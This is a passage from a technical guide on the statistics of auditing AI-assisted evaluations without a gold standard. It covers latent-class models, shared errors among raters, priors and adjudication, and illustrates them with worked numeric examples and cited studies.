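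A rater who does worse than chance can still provide useful information. Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, shows that an AI judge that is right 30% of the time contributes as much information as one that is right 70% of the time, because the team can reverse its verdicts. Li uses items with known answers to identify which judges to reverse. Without known answers, the Dawid–Skene model can identify one worse-than-chance rater among several good ones, but Passonneau and Carpenter point out that it cannot distinguish correct labels from incorrect ones if too many raters do worse than chance.

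### Fitting the model to two levels

To find out what changed between levels, the team treats the AI-assisted evaluation as one rater among the others and lets it have a different confusion matrix at each level. It does the same for the auditors, then checks which of these changes the data require. With two experts per item drawn from a common pool, two levels supply ten independent frequencies, and the team can compare four fits:

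| What may change between levels | Unknowns |
|---|---|
| Share of good outputs only | 6 |
| Share of good outputs and the evaluation's errors | 8 |
| Share of good outputs and the auditors' errors | 8 |
| All three | 10 |

The fit that lets everything change always has a likelihood at least as high as the others, because it includes them as special cases. To test whether the improvement is larger than chance would explain, the team doubles the difference in log-likelihood and compares the result to a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom for each additional unknown. The two fits with eight unknowns are equally complex, so the team can compare their likelihoods directly.

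In the running example, *d* rises from 9.5% to 18.5%. Suppose the auditors disagree with each other on 9.5% of items at the first level (*r* = 9.5%), and each party errs equally often on good and bad outputs. If *r* is still 9.5% at the second level, the fit in which only the evaluation's errors change will match the data. If *r* rises to 25.5%, the fit in which only the auditors' errors change will match. If *r* rises to 18.5%, both parties have got worse, and each now errs about 10% of the time.

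The fit in which only the share of good outputs changes is worth trying, because a worse mix of outputs can raise *r* even when the auditors' error rates on good and bad outputs stay the same. Suppose the auditors wrongly reject 2% of good outputs and wrongly accept 30% of bad ones, at both levels. If the share of good outputs falls from 85% to 43%, the auditors' overall error rate rises from about 6% to about 18%, and the rate at which they disagree with one another rises from 9.6% to 25.6%. A team that looked only at *r* would think its experts had become less reliable. The confusion matrices would show that the experts had always been poor at spotting bad outputs and were now judging more of them.

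For this reason, the team should report the fitted matrices for each level as well as the overall rates *a* and *e*. In a small audit, several of the fits may do about equally well. The team then can't tell which party changed, and choosing the simplest fit would hide that uncertainty.

### Why a second level cannot replace a second auditor

Experts are expensive, so a method that needs only one per item is appealing. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, showed how to estimate the error rates of two medical tests without a gold standard, by using both tests on two groups of people with different disease rates. Each group supplies three independent frequencies, for a total of six. If each test has the same two error rates in both groups, there are also six unknowns: four error rates and the share of sick people in each group. Hui and Walter solved the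 equations exactly and found two solutions, which are the same except that sick and healthy are swapped.

They applied the method to two skin tests for tuberculosis, the established Mantoux test and the newer Tine test, using results from 555 people in a study in a southern US school district and 1,322 people at a sanatorium in Missouri. They estimated that 2.7% of the first group and 71.7% of the second had the disease, and that the Mantoux test missed 3.4% of cases and the Tine test 3.1%. These miss rates were close to those for 362 patients whose tuberculosis had been confirmed by laboratory culture, which were 3.0% for the Mantoux test and 3.3% for the Tine test.

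In an audit, the evaluation and a single expert would replace the two tests, and two levels would replace the two groups. The share of good outputs will probably differ between levels, as the method requires. But the method also requires each party to be equally accurate at both levels, which *Diagnosing diagnostic tests* (2005) lists among the defining conditions of the Hui–Walter approach. In the audit, that assumption is in dispute. Ameur and colleagues warn against making it for AI judges, whose error rates can vary with the input.

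A calculation shows what can go wrong. Suppose 80% of outputs are good at the first level and 40% at the second. The evaluation errs on 5% of items at both, while the auditors' error rate rises from 5% to 15%. The Hui–Walter solution reproduces both audit sheets perfectly, and all its estimates are possible values:

| | True rate, first level | True rate, second level | Hui–Walter, first level | Hui–Walter, second level |
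|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation error rate | 5% | 5% | 4.4% | 9.4% |
| Auditor error rate | 5% | 15% | 6.2% | 12.1% |

The estimated error rate of the evaluation more than doubles, although the true rate has not changed. The method assumes that no one judges worse at the second level, so it attributes the whole rise to the larger share of bad outputs and spreads the auditors' new errors over both the auditors and the evaluation. Because the fit is perfect, it gives the team no reason to doubt the result.

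Sometimes the method produces an impossible estimate, which serves as a warning. If the share of good outputs falls only from 90% to 80%, with the same error rates as before, the equations put auditors' acceptance rate for good outputs at 105%. When this happens, Hui and Walter advise searching for the best solution within the possible range, but in an audit it would be wiser to conclude that somebody's accuracy has changed.

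With a second auditor, the team no longer needs to assume equal accuracy. It has three verdicts per item, so it can estimate all the error rates at each level separately and test whether accuracy is equal.

### Small samples and prior beliefs

Auditors often judge too few items for stable estimates. If an auditor has judged only five bad outputs and rejected them all, the maximum likelihood estimate of their wrong-acceptance rate is zero, and the next E-step will treat every acceptance by this auditor as proof that the output is good. A Bayesian version of the model avoids this by adding a *prior*, a belief about the error rates before seeing the data. The prior acts like a few imaginary verdicts added to each rater's record.

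The choice of prior can greatly affect an auditor's estimated error rate. By default, Pullin and colleagues' software adds eight imaginary verdicts for each true class, 60% of them right. *Data coding and diagnostic accuracy models*, a chapter of the guide to the statistical programming language Stan, suggests values that, with two classes, are equivalent to five right verdicts and one wrong one. If an auditor has judged 20 bad outputs and wrongly accepted one, the observed error rate is 5%. If the team knew the true classes, the prior from Stan's guide would raise the estimate to 8%, and Pullin and colleagues' default would raise it to 15%.

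So a default prior can raise an auditor's estimated error rate from 5% to 15%. It affects the evaluation's estimate less, because the evaluation judges every item and each auditor judges only a few. If the evaluation had wrongly accepted 10 of 200 bad outputs, Pullin and colleagues' default would raise its estimated error rate only from 5% to 6%. A team that uses such a prior will tend to blame its auditors. It should repeat the analysis with a more favourable prior and see whether the conclusion changes.

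A *hierarchical* version replaces the fixed prior with one estimated from the raters' verdicts. It assumes that the raters' error rates vary around a common average, and pulls the estimates for raters with few verdicts towards it. Pullin and colleagues cite simulations and examples in which this version generally predicted the true classes better than the original model. It suits a pool of auditors who have each judged a few items. The pool should exclude the evaluation, however, because pulling its error rates and the experts' towards each other would obscure the difference that the audit is meant to measure.

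Priors can also express what a team already knows about individual readers. Raykar and colleagues worked on software that detects cancer in medical images, where only a biopsy can settle the diagnosis and the readers range from leading specialists to novices. Their model lets a team set separate priors for each reader's sensitivity and specificity, so the team can trust a particular expert more from the start. The model did better than majority voting in their experiments.

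Passonneau and Carpenter used only a very weak prior, because they had many labels. For each of 45 words, they collected up to 25 crowdworker labels for each of about 1,000 sentences, with each label identifying the dictionary sense in which the sentence used the word. Trained students had labeled the same words earlier, and their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was below 0.5 for 20 of the words. Yet for 42 of the words, 80% of the labels the model inferred from the crowdworkers' answers had a probability above 0.99. The crowdworkers' labels cost $0.33 per sentence, compared with $0.70 for the students'.

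This shows that many mediocre verdicts can produce a confident answer even where agreement is low. But 0.99 is the model's own confidence, which depends on the crowdworkers' errors being independent. Passonneau and Carpenter had no answers known to be correct to check it against, and for many words the model's labels often differed from the students'. Most audits also could not afford 25 experts per item.

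The Dawid–Skene model can lose its advantage over a plain average when there are few items to score. *AGORA* (Ahn, 2026) combined the scores of five AI judges and measured how well the resulting rankings matched human ratings. On 1,600 news summaries, the Dawid–Skene model reached a rank correlation of 0.555, against 0.521 for a plain average. On random subsets of 50 summaries, nearly all of this advantage disappeared, with correlations of 0.529 and 0.526. With 50 translations, the model did slightly worse than the plain average.

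Ahn attributes this to the size of the confusion matrices. A judge that scores summaries from 1 to 5 has a table of 25 cells, and 50 summaries leave most of those cells nearly empty. AGORA, Ahn's alternative, places all items on a single quality scale and describes each judge by how sharply its scores respond to quality and where on the scale it moves from one score to the next. This takes five numbers per judge instead of 25. With 50 items, AGORA had the highest correlation of all the methods tested on each of the three datasets.

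An audit with two verdicts has only two unknown rates per rater, so the loss should be smaller. A team whose experts grade outputs from 1 to 5 could therefore get steadier estimates by first reducing the grades to "correct" and "incorrect", though it would lose some detail. In Li's experiments, when half of each dataset's known answers were available for calibration, a version with a single error rate per AI judge performed about as well as the full Dawid–Skene model, which suggests that simple models often suffice. All of these methods still rely on conditional independence or a close substitute for it. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) explains that without such an assumption, the verdicts can only narrow the error rates to a range.

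## When shared errors and hard items mislead the model

The formula for *r* and the Dawid–Skene model both infer accuracy from agreement, so they overrate raters who agree because they make the same mistakes.

### Two experts with the same misconception

Suppose two pharmacists audit a system's drug doses, and both learned dose limits that have since changed. Each errs on 15% of items, often the same ones. The *covariance* of their errors measures this overlap. It is the share of items on which both are wrong, minus the share expected if their errors were independent. Independent experts would both be wrong on 0.15 × 0.15 = 2.25% of items. With a covariance of 0.08 (a correlation of about 0.63), the pharmacists are both wrong on 10.25%. They differ when exactly one of them is wrong, so

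*r* = 2 × (0.15 − 0.1025) = 9.5%

The shared misconception lowers *r* from 25.5% to 9.5%, which is what the team would expect from experts who err 5% of the time. The evaluation errs on 5% of items, independently of the pharmacists, so *d* is still 18.5%. The formula for *a* therefore gives 15%, and the team will blame the AI-assisted evaluation for its experts' errors.

A count of how the three verdicts line up doesn't help, because both explanations predict the same counts:

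| Pattern in 10,000 items | Items | Evaluation wrong, if *a* = 15% and experts err independently on 5% | Evaluation wrong, if *a* = 5% and experts share errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 7,675 | 4 | 51 |
| Both experts contradict the evaluation | 1,375 | 1,354 | 401 |
| The experts differ | 950 | 142 | 48 |

When both experts contradict the evaluation, they are right 98% of the time under one explanation and 29% under the other.

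The Dawid–Skene model is wrong in the same way. If 80% of the outputs are good, it fits the verdicts perfectly but estimates that 73% are good, that the evaluation errs on 15% of items and that the experts err on 5%. These estimates match the "Evaluation errs more" case from the audit sheet of 10,000 items, which the second expert was supposed to rule in or out.

Pepe and Janes (2005), in *Insights into Latent Class Analysis*, solved the three-rater model exactly, and their formulas show where the error comes from. In the model, a rater's ability to tell good outputs from bad, measured by Youden's *J*, is proportional to the square root of

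*C* = (covariance with rater 2 × covariance with rater 3) / (covariance between raters 2 and 3)

These covariances are between verdicts, not between errors. A misconception shared by the two experts raises the covariance between their verdicts. This lowers the evaluation's estimated *J*, which has that covariance in its denominator. It also raises each expert's estimated *J*, where the covariance is in the numerator. *Latent Class Analysis of Diagnostic Tests* (Torrance, 1994) reports the same pattern.

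### Errors the evaluation shares with its auditors

Now suppose the AI system learned from the same textbooks as the experts, including their mistakes. The evaluation and the experts each err on 15% of items, and the evaluation and any one expert are wrong together on 10.25%. Then

*d* = 0.15 + 0.15 − 2 × 0.1025 = 9.5%

An expert errs on 68% of the items the evaluation gets wrong, but on only 5.6% of the items it gets right. If the experts' errors are otherwise independent, *r* is about 15.5%. The formula for *a* becomes

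1 − 2*a* = 0.81 / √0.69 = 0.975

so *a* appears to be about 1.3%. The true figure is 15%.

Of the 1,500 wrong verdicts in 10,000, both experts endorse about 700, only one endorses about 650, and both catch the remaining 150 or so. If the evaluation's error rate was 5% at the previous level, with independent errors and equally accurate experts, *d* was also 9.5% there. The team would conclude that the error rate had fallen from 5% to 1.3% when it had tripled to 15%.

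### Where shared errors come from

Hard items produce shared errors even among experts who work separately. Suppose a quarter of the items are hard. Experts err on 45% of those and 5% of the rest, which averages 15%, and their errors are independent once the difficulty is fixed. Two experts are then both wrong on 5.25% of items, *r* is 19.5%, and the formula gives an error rate of 11%. If the evaluation has the same error rates on hard and easy items, *d* is also 19.5%, and the experts and the evaluation all appear to err on 11% of items instead of 15%.

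Difficulty alone can lower *r* only so far if experts do no worse than guess on hard items. In the extreme case, experts who err 15% of the time guess on 30% of items and are always right on the others. They disagree on half of the items they guess on, so *r* is 15%. It cannot go lower unless most experts are wrong on some items. The pharmacists' *r* of 9.5% therefore requires something that misleads experts, such as an outdated rule.

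Reviewers who rely on the same sources can make the same errors. Two auditors who consult the same guideline will repeat any error in it, and reviewers who search the same databases will tend to miss the same papers.

*Can We Trust This Evaluation?* lists further causes of shared errors among AI systems: overlapping training text, similar training on human preferences and leaked test questions. It uses the term "correlation collapse" for a panel that looks confident because its members share a bias. In one of its tests, 17 AI judges each chose between two answers to questions from the exam benchmark MMLU, and the majority was wrong on 23% of items. If the judges had erred independently and equally often, each would have needed an error rate of about 41% to produce that result, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Shared errors are a more natural explanation, although faults in the answer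 key may account for some of the 23%.

### Checking the model against known answers

Medical researchers have sometimes been able to compare a latent-class model's estimates with the truth. Pepe and Janes used results from 666 people who took three hearing tests and whose hearing status was also known from a gold standard. They fitted the model without the gold standard, then compared:

| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 |
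|---|---|---|---|
| Impaired hearing detected, model's estimate | 84.1% | 76.2% | 89.8% |
| Impaired hearing detected, actual | 66.4% | 62.5% | 75.1% |
| False alarms, model's estimate | 12.9% | 13.3% | 31.2% |
| False alarms, actual | 40.1% | 36.0% | 53.7% |

All three tests looked much more accurate than they were. The model also estimated that 54% of the people had impaired hearing, when the true figure was 42%. For the 207 people with three positive tests, it estimated a 99% probability of impairment, but only 63% of them were impaired. The tests shared errors, which nobody could have discovered from the results of three tests alone.

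*When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers?* (Spencer, 2008) describes a study in which Kreuter, Yan and Tourangeau asked University of Maryland graduates about bad grades in three differently worded questions. University records showed who had received a D or an F. Of those graduates, 26%, 59% and 25% failed to report it on the three questions, but the latent-class model estimated these rates at 2%, 45% and 1%. This is probably because people who hid or forgot a bad grade on one question also did so on the others. Their answers were consistent, so the model classified most of them as having no bad grade to report.

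### What the latent class represents

The model finds two classes that explain the pattern of verdicts, but they may not be the true classes. In the survey, they were closer to "admits a bad grade" and "does not admit one". In an audit, they could be "looks right to people trained in this field" and "looks wrong to them".

Pepe and Janes object that researchers often fit the model without first defining the disease, which leaves the meaning of "accuracy" unclear. They strongly advise against using the model with only three tests. In the published version, *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007), they ask researchers to justify their assumptions about dependence using a clear definition of the disease and knowledge of how the tests work.

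Spencer gives a legal example of the same ambiguity. If a defendant committed the crime but the prosecution didn't prove it, a "guilty" verdict is factually correct but wrong under the rules of evidence. A model of judges' and juries' verdicts would give error rates without showing which standard they refer to. An audit has the same problem if some experts mark an answer "correct" because it is true and others because it follows current guidelines.

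Spencer also explains why latent-class estimates often make raters look more accurate than they are. A 1988 result by Uebersax implies that, under certain conditions, the model's error rates within each class are no higher than the true ones. One condition is that the true verdict has no further influence on the raters once the latent class is fixed. The evaluation in the pharmacists' example breaks this condition because it is often right where both experts are wrong, so it looks worse than it is. Spencer adds that even when the result holds, it doesn't show whether the model overstates or understates the total number of errors of each kind. A team therefore can't assume that its estimate of *a* is a lower bound.

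### Rival models and the case for using them

An obvious response is to model the dependence. Spencer credits Vacek with doing so in 1985, by letting pairs of tests have correlated errors within each class. But every covariance adds an unknown. With three raters, giving each pair one covariance for good outputs and another for bad ones adds six unknowns to the original seven, and the data still supply only seven frequencies. It takes at least five raters to have as many frequencies as unknowns, with 31 of each.

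Researchers can reduce the number of unknowns by assuming a simpler pattern of dependence. Erosheva and Joutard name two common choices in *Estimating Diagnostic Error without a Gold Standard*. A Gaussian random-effects model gives each item a hidden quantity, drawn from a bell curve, that shifts every rater's chance of error. A finite-mixture model assumes that some items are so clear that everyone judges them correctly, and that errors on the rest are independent.

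Both models describe hard items reasonably, but they can give different error rates. Albert and Dodd (2004), in *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models*, showed that estimates of accuracy can be biased when the assumed dependence is wrong, and that with few tests, researchers may not be able to tell from the fit which model is right. This is worse than ordinary uncertainty because a team could fit one model, find that it passes every check, and never learn that another model passes equally well but attributes the errors to a different party.

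Defenders of latent-class models reply that shared errors usually cause only modest bias. *Effects of dependent errors in the assessment of diagnostic test performance* (Torrance-Rynard and Walter, 1997) found that estimates from the independence model are often only slightly biased. *Understanding the effects of conditional dependence in research studies* (2016) simulated tests whose accuracy depended on a patient characteristic that the model left out. The bias was generally small even when the characteristic had a moderate effect, and when there was bias, adding a covariance to the model worked well.

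*Concerns about composite reference standards in diagnostic research* (Dendukuri and colleagues, 2018) defends latent-class analysis against the alternative of combining several tests by a fixed rule and treating the result as the diagnosis. The latent-class model at least gives each patient a probability of disease and can allow for dependence between the tests.

The running example supports the defenders when the errors are only mildly dependent. If the pharmacists' errors had a covariance of 0.01 instead of 0.08, the formula would estimate the evaluation's error rate at 6.7%, when the true rate is 5%. At 0.03, the estimate would be 9.7%. So the independence model is a sensible starting point for a team with good reason to expect little overlap. But the hearing tests show that overlap can also be large, and expert audits of difficult AI output have several of the features that make large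 overlap likely.

### Models of item difficulty

Instead of a covariance for every pair of raters, a team can give every item its own difficulty. GLAD, a model published by Whitehill and colleagues in 2009, gives each rater an ability α and each item a clarity β. The chance of a right verdict is

1 / (1 + *e*^(−αβ))

Here *e* is the mathematical constant, not the auditor error rate. An able rater is almost always right about a clear item. As β falls towards zero, everyone's chance of being right approaches 50%. The model can therefore explain why several good experts fail on the same item even if none of them is careless.

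But GLAD treats a hard item as one on which able raters guess. It cannot represent an item that most able raters get wrong, and these items cause the greatest harm in the pharmacists' example. The model also needs many verdicts per item. If an output has two verdicts for and one against, the item may be difficult or one rater may have made a mistake, and there is little other evidence to show which.

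Item-response models come from educational testing, where they estimate students' ability and questions' difficulty together. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* uses a version in which each item has a position on a scale, and each judge has a general lean and responds more or less strongly to that position. The paper states that the position represents the panel's consensus, not correctness.

Even so, the model was useful for deciding which verdicts to recheck. In the MMLU test, 6.2% of the majority verdicts were wrong in the half of items that the paper's method rated safest, compared with 9.3% in the half selected using the Dawid–Skene probabilities. Both rates are much lower than 23%, but the remaining errors include confident mistakes on which the judges agreed. The panel's uncertainty, one of the method's three warning signals, can't detect those mistakes.

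Random-effects models estimate how much difficulty varies across items, rather than the difficulty of each item. This leaves far fewer unknowns, but it requires assuming a shape for the variation, and a small panel can't test that assumption. According to *Bayesian approaches to modeling the conditional dependence between multiple diagnostic tests* (2001), classical methods need at least four different tests to estimate the dependence between them. A Bayesian analysis can work with fewer, but it then relies on prior beliefs for what the data can't determine.

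The team must also decide where to allow the dependence. Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, point out that researchers often don't know whether tests share errors in every class or only in some. Experts might all accept the same plausible but wrong answers, for example, but reject good answers through unrelated slips. Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, tested a way to postpone the choice by including many possible dependencies, with priors that pull each one towards zero.

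### Asking one AI judge ten times

A team short of raters might run the same AI judge several times and enter each run as a separate rater. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, tested whether repeated verdicts are independent. They had seven open-weight models judge 250 answers ten times under each of three prompts, for a total of 52,500 verdicts. People had already labeled whether each answer matched a reference.

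The repeated verdicts were far from independent. On the part of the benchmark with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the correlation between two verdicts on the same item was between 0.50 and 0.93, after separating right answers from wrong ones. If ρ is this correlation, *N* verdicts carry as much information as

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

independent verdicts. Ten verdicts were worth between 1.07 and 1.81. More runs would hardly help, because the formula never exceeds 1/ρ, which is 1.25 when ρ is 0.8.

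Zhang and Martinez fitted a latent-class model that assumed errors were independent. It underestimated the judge's total error (the sum of its error rates on right and wrong answers) in all 42 combinations of model, prompt and dataset, with a median shortfall of 31 percentage points. When a judge gives the same wrong verdict ten times, the latent-class model treats the repeats as agreement among ten independent raters and counts the verdict as correct.

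Their alternative, a beta-binomial model, assumes that the judge's chance of accepting an output varies from item to item, around one average for good outputs and another for bad ones. The parameter ρ describes how widely it varies. The model underestimated the total error in 26 of the 42 combinations, and its median error was 13 points. On the balanced part of the benchmark, 90% of its intervals for the rate of wrong acceptance contained the value calculated from human labels, compared with none of the independence model's intervals.

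The correction needs at least five verdicts per item, because with four, two very different judges can produce the same data. In one of the paper's examples, half of the outputs are good, and the judge accepts 15% of bad outputs and rejects 10% of good ones. The same verdicts could come from a set in which a quarter of the outputs are good and the judge accepts 38% of bad outputs and rejects 5% of good ones. The judge's overall error rate is 12.5% in the first case and 30% in the second.

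On the balanced data, the intervals were also about twelve times wider than the independence model's. In simulations with ρ at 0.9, the model still understated a total error of 25 points by about 19 points. If a judge almost never changes its answer, repeated runs can't show whether it is right. Zhang and Martinez also treated the human labels as correct, although they found some difficult to settle. For an audit, it is better to treat all runs of one judge as a single rater and spend the money on raters with different backgrounds.

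### What an AI judge's scores can identify

Sometimes a team only wants to know which of several AI systems is best, which takes less information than estimating error rates. Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Judging LLMs*, worked out when an AI judge's scores are enough for this. They represented the judge and the systems as points in a *simplex*, which is a line segment for two possible scores and a triangle for three.

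With two scores, the ends of the segment are the judge's acceptance rates for bad and good outputs. Each system's acceptance rate is between them, closer to the good end if more of its outputs are good. Suppose a judge accepts 60% of one system's outputs and 50% of another's. If the judge accepts 90% of good outputs and 30% of bad ones, the true shares of good outputs are 50% and 33%. If it accepts 70% and 40%, the shares are 67% and 33%. The first system is ahead either way, as long as the judge does better than chance and treats both systems alike.

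This no longer holds with three scores, because the judge's errors can favour one mixture of scores over another. Suppose system A receives scores of 1, 2 and 3 on 40%, 35% and 25% of its answers, and system B on 30%, 60% and 10%. If the judge is perfect, A has the higher average, 1.85 against 1.80. If the judge gives a 1 to three in ten answers that deserve a 2, and is otherwise right, B has the higher true average, 2.06 against 2.00. Vossler and colleagues show that adding judges doesn't remove this ambiguity.

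The difficult condition is again that the judge treats all systems alike. To see how much it mattered, Vossler and colleagues gradually relaxed it and recalculated the rankings of systems on five benchmarks. The new rankings had a correlation above 0.95 with the originals on three benchmarks, but only 0.86 and 0.77 on the other two. Allowing for unknown judge quality also produced wider intervals that better reflected the uncertainty in the rankings. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, 89% of these intervals contained the system's true rank, compared with 56% for a standard method that accounts only for sampling error.

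These results help a team that compares systems at one level, but they don't identify the evaluation's error rate. They also assume that the evaluation judges the same way at every level.

### Reporting a range

A team can relax independence in its own audit in the same way, by calculating *a* under several assumptions about shared errors. Let *c* be the covariance between two experts' errors and *g* the covariance between the evaluation's errors and an expert's. The formula for *a* then becomes

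1 − 2*a* = (1 − 2*d* − 4*g*) / √(1 − 2*r* − 4*c*)

With both covariances at zero, this is the original formula. For *d* = 18.5% and *r* = 9.5%, it gives:

| Covariance between experts, *c* | Auditor error rate *e* | *a* if *g* = 0 | *a* if *g* = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 15.0% | 19.4% |
| 0.02 | 7.3% | 13.1% | 17.8% |
| 0.04 | 9.7% | 10.9% | 15.9% |
| 0.06 | 12.3% | 8.3% | 13.6% |
| 0.08 | 15.0% | 5.0% | 10.7% |

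In the column with *g* = 0, the evaluation errs more often than the experts until *c* reaches about 0.04. So a team that blames the evaluation should be able to argue that its experts' errors overlap too little for *c* to be that high. This is easier to argue if the experts come from different countries and schools of thought. If the team has items with known answers, it can estimate the covariances directly. NIH describes follow-up work by Albert and Dodd in which having known answers for even a small share of cases made the estimates insensitive to the assumed dependence.

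The range for the evaluation's error rate, *a*, is widest when we assume nothing about how the errors depend on each other. In the pharmacists' audit, the three verdicts agree on 7,675 of 10,000 items. Even if all of those verdicts are right, the evaluation could be wrong on anywhere from none to all of the other 2,325 items, so *a* could be anywhere from 0% to 23%. If some unanimous verdicts are wrong, the upper limit is higher.

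### When the estimate is impossible

Sometimes the data do reveal that an assumption is false. Suppose *d* is 9.5% and *r* is 19%. The formula with independent errors gives

1 − 2*a* = 0.81 / √0.62 = 1.029

so *a* would be −1.4%. An *r* of 19% implies that experts err on about 10.6% of items, and even a perfect evaluation would then differ from an expert on 10.6%. The observed 9.5% is too low.

Two experts can differ only if one of them differs from the evaluation, so *r* can never exceed 2*d*. Here it equals 2*d*, which means the experts never both contradict the evaluation. Independent experts with an error rate of 10.6% would both be wrong on 1.1% of items, or 113 in 10,000, and would both contradict a perfect evaluation on all of those. Unless the experts somehow avoid making the same mistakes, the evaluation must be wrong along with them on at least 1.1% of items. These shared errors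 could come from common training, or the experts may have seen the evaluation's verdicts before giving their own.

Before drawing that conclusion, the team should rule out chance. With *d* at 9.5%, the estimate becomes negative once *r* passes 17.2%. An observed *r* of 19% is well within sampling error of that limit if only 200 items have two expert verdicts, but not if 5,000 do.

A team should not round a negative estimate up to zero and report a perfect evaluation. An estimate within the possible range does not guarantee that the assumptions hold, since the pharmacists' audit and the audit with shared textbook errors both produced such estimates even though the assumptions failed.

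## Building a better reference than one expert's verdict

The team can narrow the range for the evaluation error rate by establishing the true verdict on even some of its items. It can poll more experts, have them debate, consult someone more senior, or use items whose answers it already knows. All of these cost more than one expert's opinion, and most still leave some errors.

### Panels and senior adjudicators

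In a panel, three or more experts judge each item separately and the majority verdict becomes the reference. If each expert errs on 15% of items and their errors are independent, at least two out of three are wrong on 6.1% of items. With five experts, the majority is wrong on 2.7%.

A third vote matters only when the first two differ, so the team can get the same 6.1% error rate with less work by calling in a third expert for only those items, which make up 25.5% of the total. If the third expert is a senior specialist who errs on only 5% of items, the remaining error falls to 3.5%. Most of that comes from items on which the first two experts made the same mistake, because the senior specialist never sees them.

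Such items are much more common when experts share a misconception, as the two pharmacists did. Suppose an outdated rule misleads every ordinary expert on about 10% of items, the senior specialist knows the new rule, and all other errors are independent:

| Reference | Verdicts per item | Wrong, if errors are independent | Wrong, if experts share a misconception |
|---|---|---|---|
| One expert | 1 | 15% | 15% |
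| Majority of three | 3 | 6.1% | 10.8% |
| Majority of five | 5 | 2.7% | 10.1% |
| Two experts, senior specialist settles splits | 2.1 to 2.3 | 3.5% | 10.7% |
| Senior specialist alone | 1 | 5% | 5% |

In the last column, a senior specialist who sees only the splits is hardly better than a third ordinary expert, but the error would fall to 5% if the specialist alone judged every item. These figures assume that the specialist doesn't hold the misconception. Seniority doesn't guarantee this, since someone who trained long ago may be more likely to remember the old rule.

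### What discussion adds to a vote

Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, compared grades set by majority vote with grades set by discussion until consensus. Three retina specialists separately graded photographs of the back of the eye on a five-step scale for diabetic retinopathy, the damage that diabetes does to the retina. They then reviewed every image they had graded differently, partly in live sessions, until they agreed on a grade. The consensus grade was moderate disease or worse for 210 of the 1,813 images in the final set.

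The individual specialists had detected 74% to 82% of the 210 cases identified by that consensus, and their majority vote had detected 88.1%. The vote missed 25 cases, recording no disease in 22 of them. It wrongly reported moderate or worse disease in only 10 of the other 1,603 images.

In the discussions, the specialists also found that the standard definitions left the boundaries between grades unclear. Many of their disagreements disappeared once they agreed on more precise definitions. For a related condition, swelling at the centre of the retina, some had been applying a different rule about how close certain deposits had to be to the centre. In a vote, this would have counted as ordinary disagreement, and the rule with more followers would have won.

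The better reference also changed the team's view of its AI system. When the team tested detection of mild or worse disease against the majority vote, giving the system sharper images seemed to improve its performance by only about 1%. Against the consensus, the same change raised the AUC (the chance that the system scores a random diseased image above a random healthy one) from 0.952 to 0.984. Errors in the vote had hidden most of the improvement, just as auditors' errors make a real change in *d* look smaller.

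However, the 11.9% of cases that the vote missed is an imperfect measure of its error. The same specialists cast the votes and formed the consensus, so they were reconsidering their own verdicts, and one of them may have persuaded the others of something false. They did not re-examine images on which all three had agreed. If the specialists' misses were independent, exactly two of them would have missed the same case about 12% of the time, which fits the result well. But an error that all three made could not have been detected. An outside panel of three ophthalmologists did somewhat worse, with its majority vote detecting 83.8% of the cases.

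Krause and colleagues warn that adjudication takes a lot of time and money. They used it for their test images and for 3,737 images used to tune the system, a number equal to 0.22% of the training set. An audit team could likewise reserve adjudication for a small part of its sample.

### Letting the author reply

Fuller review, including replies from the question writers, lowered the share of disputed biology, chemistry and health questions in Humanity's Last Exam from 25% to 18%. Getting these replies takes little work, because the team needs one only when somebody objects to a question.

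However, a rebuttal can only reduce the number of errors found, because nobody rechecks the questions that reviewers passed. Authors also have a reason to defend their own questions. A team can reduce both problems by asking authors to recheck some questions that drew no objection, and by having someone with no stake read both sides and decide.

An AI system can easily defend its own answer, and it may point to a source that the auditor overlooked. But it may also argue well for a wrong answer, so the adjudicator should check the sources and calculations in the defence and ignore how convincing it sounds.

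### The bias from re-examining only discrepancies

Adjudicating only the items on which the evaluation and the auditor differ saves money, but it can bias the results. Medical researchers call this method *discrepancy analysis*. They compare a new test with an imperfect reference test and give a third test, the resolver, to patients whose two results conflict. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review, notes that experts typically advise against the method because its estimates are biased. *The American Society for Microbiology collaboration with the CDC* also gives "discrepant testing" as an example of how bias can arise when researchers establish the truth for only some of the specimens.

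Even a perfect adjudicator who sees only discrepancies in an audit will miss the items on which the evaluation and the auditor are both wrong. If *b* is again the share of those items, the adjudicator will find an evaluation error rate of *a* − *b* instead of the true rate, *a*.

When the errors are independent, reviewing only the discrepancies misses few of the evaluation's errors. With *a* at 5% and *e* at 15%, the adjudicator reviews 1,850 discrepancies in 10,000 items and finds that the evaluation was wrong in 425 of them, an error rate of 4.25%. This is slightly below the true 5% because the other 75 errors were shared by the expert and remain among the matching verdicts. The review also shows that the expert's errors caused most of the 18.5% disagreement.

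Adjudicating only the discrepancies can badly underestimate the evaluation's error rate when the evaluation and the auditors share errors. With the AI system that learned its mistakes from the experts' textbooks, the evaluation and the auditors each err on 15% of items, and both are wrong on 10.25%. A perfect adjudicator of the discrepancies therefore finds an error rate of 4.75% instead of 15%. If the evaluation and the auditors had each erred on 5% of items at the previous level, with independent errors, the adjudicator would have found 4.75% there too. The team would then see no change even though the evaluation's error rate had tripled.

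The remedy is to adjudicate a random sample of the agreements as well. The evaluation error rate is then

*a* = *d* × (share of discrepancies in which the evaluation is wrong) + (1 − *d*) × (share of agreements in which it is wrong)

In the textbook example, 9,050 of the 10,000 items are agreements, and 11.3% of those are wrong. A sample of 300 agreements would contain about 34 wrong verdicts. The estimated error rate would be 15%, with 4.75% from the discrepancies and about 10.25% from the agreements, and a margin of sampling error of about 3 points. The 300 extra adjudications would therefore show an error rate about three times as high as the discrepancies alone did. *JEV-as-a-Judge* took a similar precaution.

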